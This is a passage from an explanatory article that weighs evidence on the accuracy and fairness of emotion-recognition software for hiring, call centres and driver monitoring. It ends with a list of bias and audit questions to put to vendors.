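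This is a serious objection to software sold as a detector of stress or hidden anger. It is weaker against scoring a call-centre agent's tone, because customers respond to the tone whatever the agent feels. The vendor would still have to show that the score predicts something the employer may reasonably care about, such as how customers rate the call.

Defenders argue that an audited system can be more consistent than human judges, and the ratings of acted speech partly support them. Given the reliability of those ratings (0.22 for one rater and 0.74 for the average of ten), one more rater would correlate with the average of ten at about √(0.22 × 0.74) = 0.40, while Licht's best model reached 0.715. The model's score may well be closer than a single manager's judgment to what most people would hear.

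That advantage is less certain outside the studio, since the best correlation in parliament was only 0.456. Consistency also has a drawback, because one system applies the same offset to every applicant, while the individual quirks of a hundred interviewers partly cancel out. Stereotypes the interviewers share would remain, though, and these are much easier to test for in software than in a hundred people.

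Business groups that opposed the California bill, including TechNet, cited useful applications rather than evidence of accuracy. They wanted to keep tools that detect shouting or calls for help, unsafe driving and inappropriate behaviour towards customers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the accuracy of tools that read emotion, gait or brain activity an open question.

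Critics have good evidence that expression is a weak guide to feeling, and defenders have some evidence that software agrees with a panel of listeners better than one person does. Neither finding shows whether the scores help employers choose better employees. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning applicants to software or to ordinary interviewers, then comparing their later job performance and the selection rates by gender and age. Until someone runs such a trial, rejecting an applicant over an enthusiasm score is hard to justify. Drowsiness warnings are easier to justify, because developers can check them against a driver's eyelids and steering, and a false alarm does little harm.

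### Questions for a vendor

- Does the score measure felt, expressed or perceived emotion, or only movement? What evidence links it to the outcome we care about, such as job performance, complaints or crashes?

- What is the signed gap in mean error between women and men, and between age groups, with 95% intervals? How many people did you test, who rated them, and did the recordings resemble ours?

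- At our cut-off, what share of each group scores above it? Please give the figures for slightly higher and lower cut-offs too. If we average scores over many recordings, how large is the gap in standard deviations of those averages?

- How often does the system miss real cases and raise false alarms in each group, including older women and older men separately?

- What happens to people it can't score, for example because of glasses, a poor phone line or a face it fails to find? Do they count as failures?

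- Does the system use gender, age or a personal baseline when it computes a score? If it calibrates some people, why not everyone?

- Which legal exception or category do you rely on in each place where we would use it? Will you give us the data we need to answer a complaint four years from now?

- Can a reviewer judge the recording before seeing the score? A reviewer who sees it first may simply agree with it.

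- Will you tell us before you change the model, and repeat the audit on the new version?

- How many people have your customers rejected, warned or treated on the basis of these scores, by gender and age? A regulator can require this answer even if a buyer can't.
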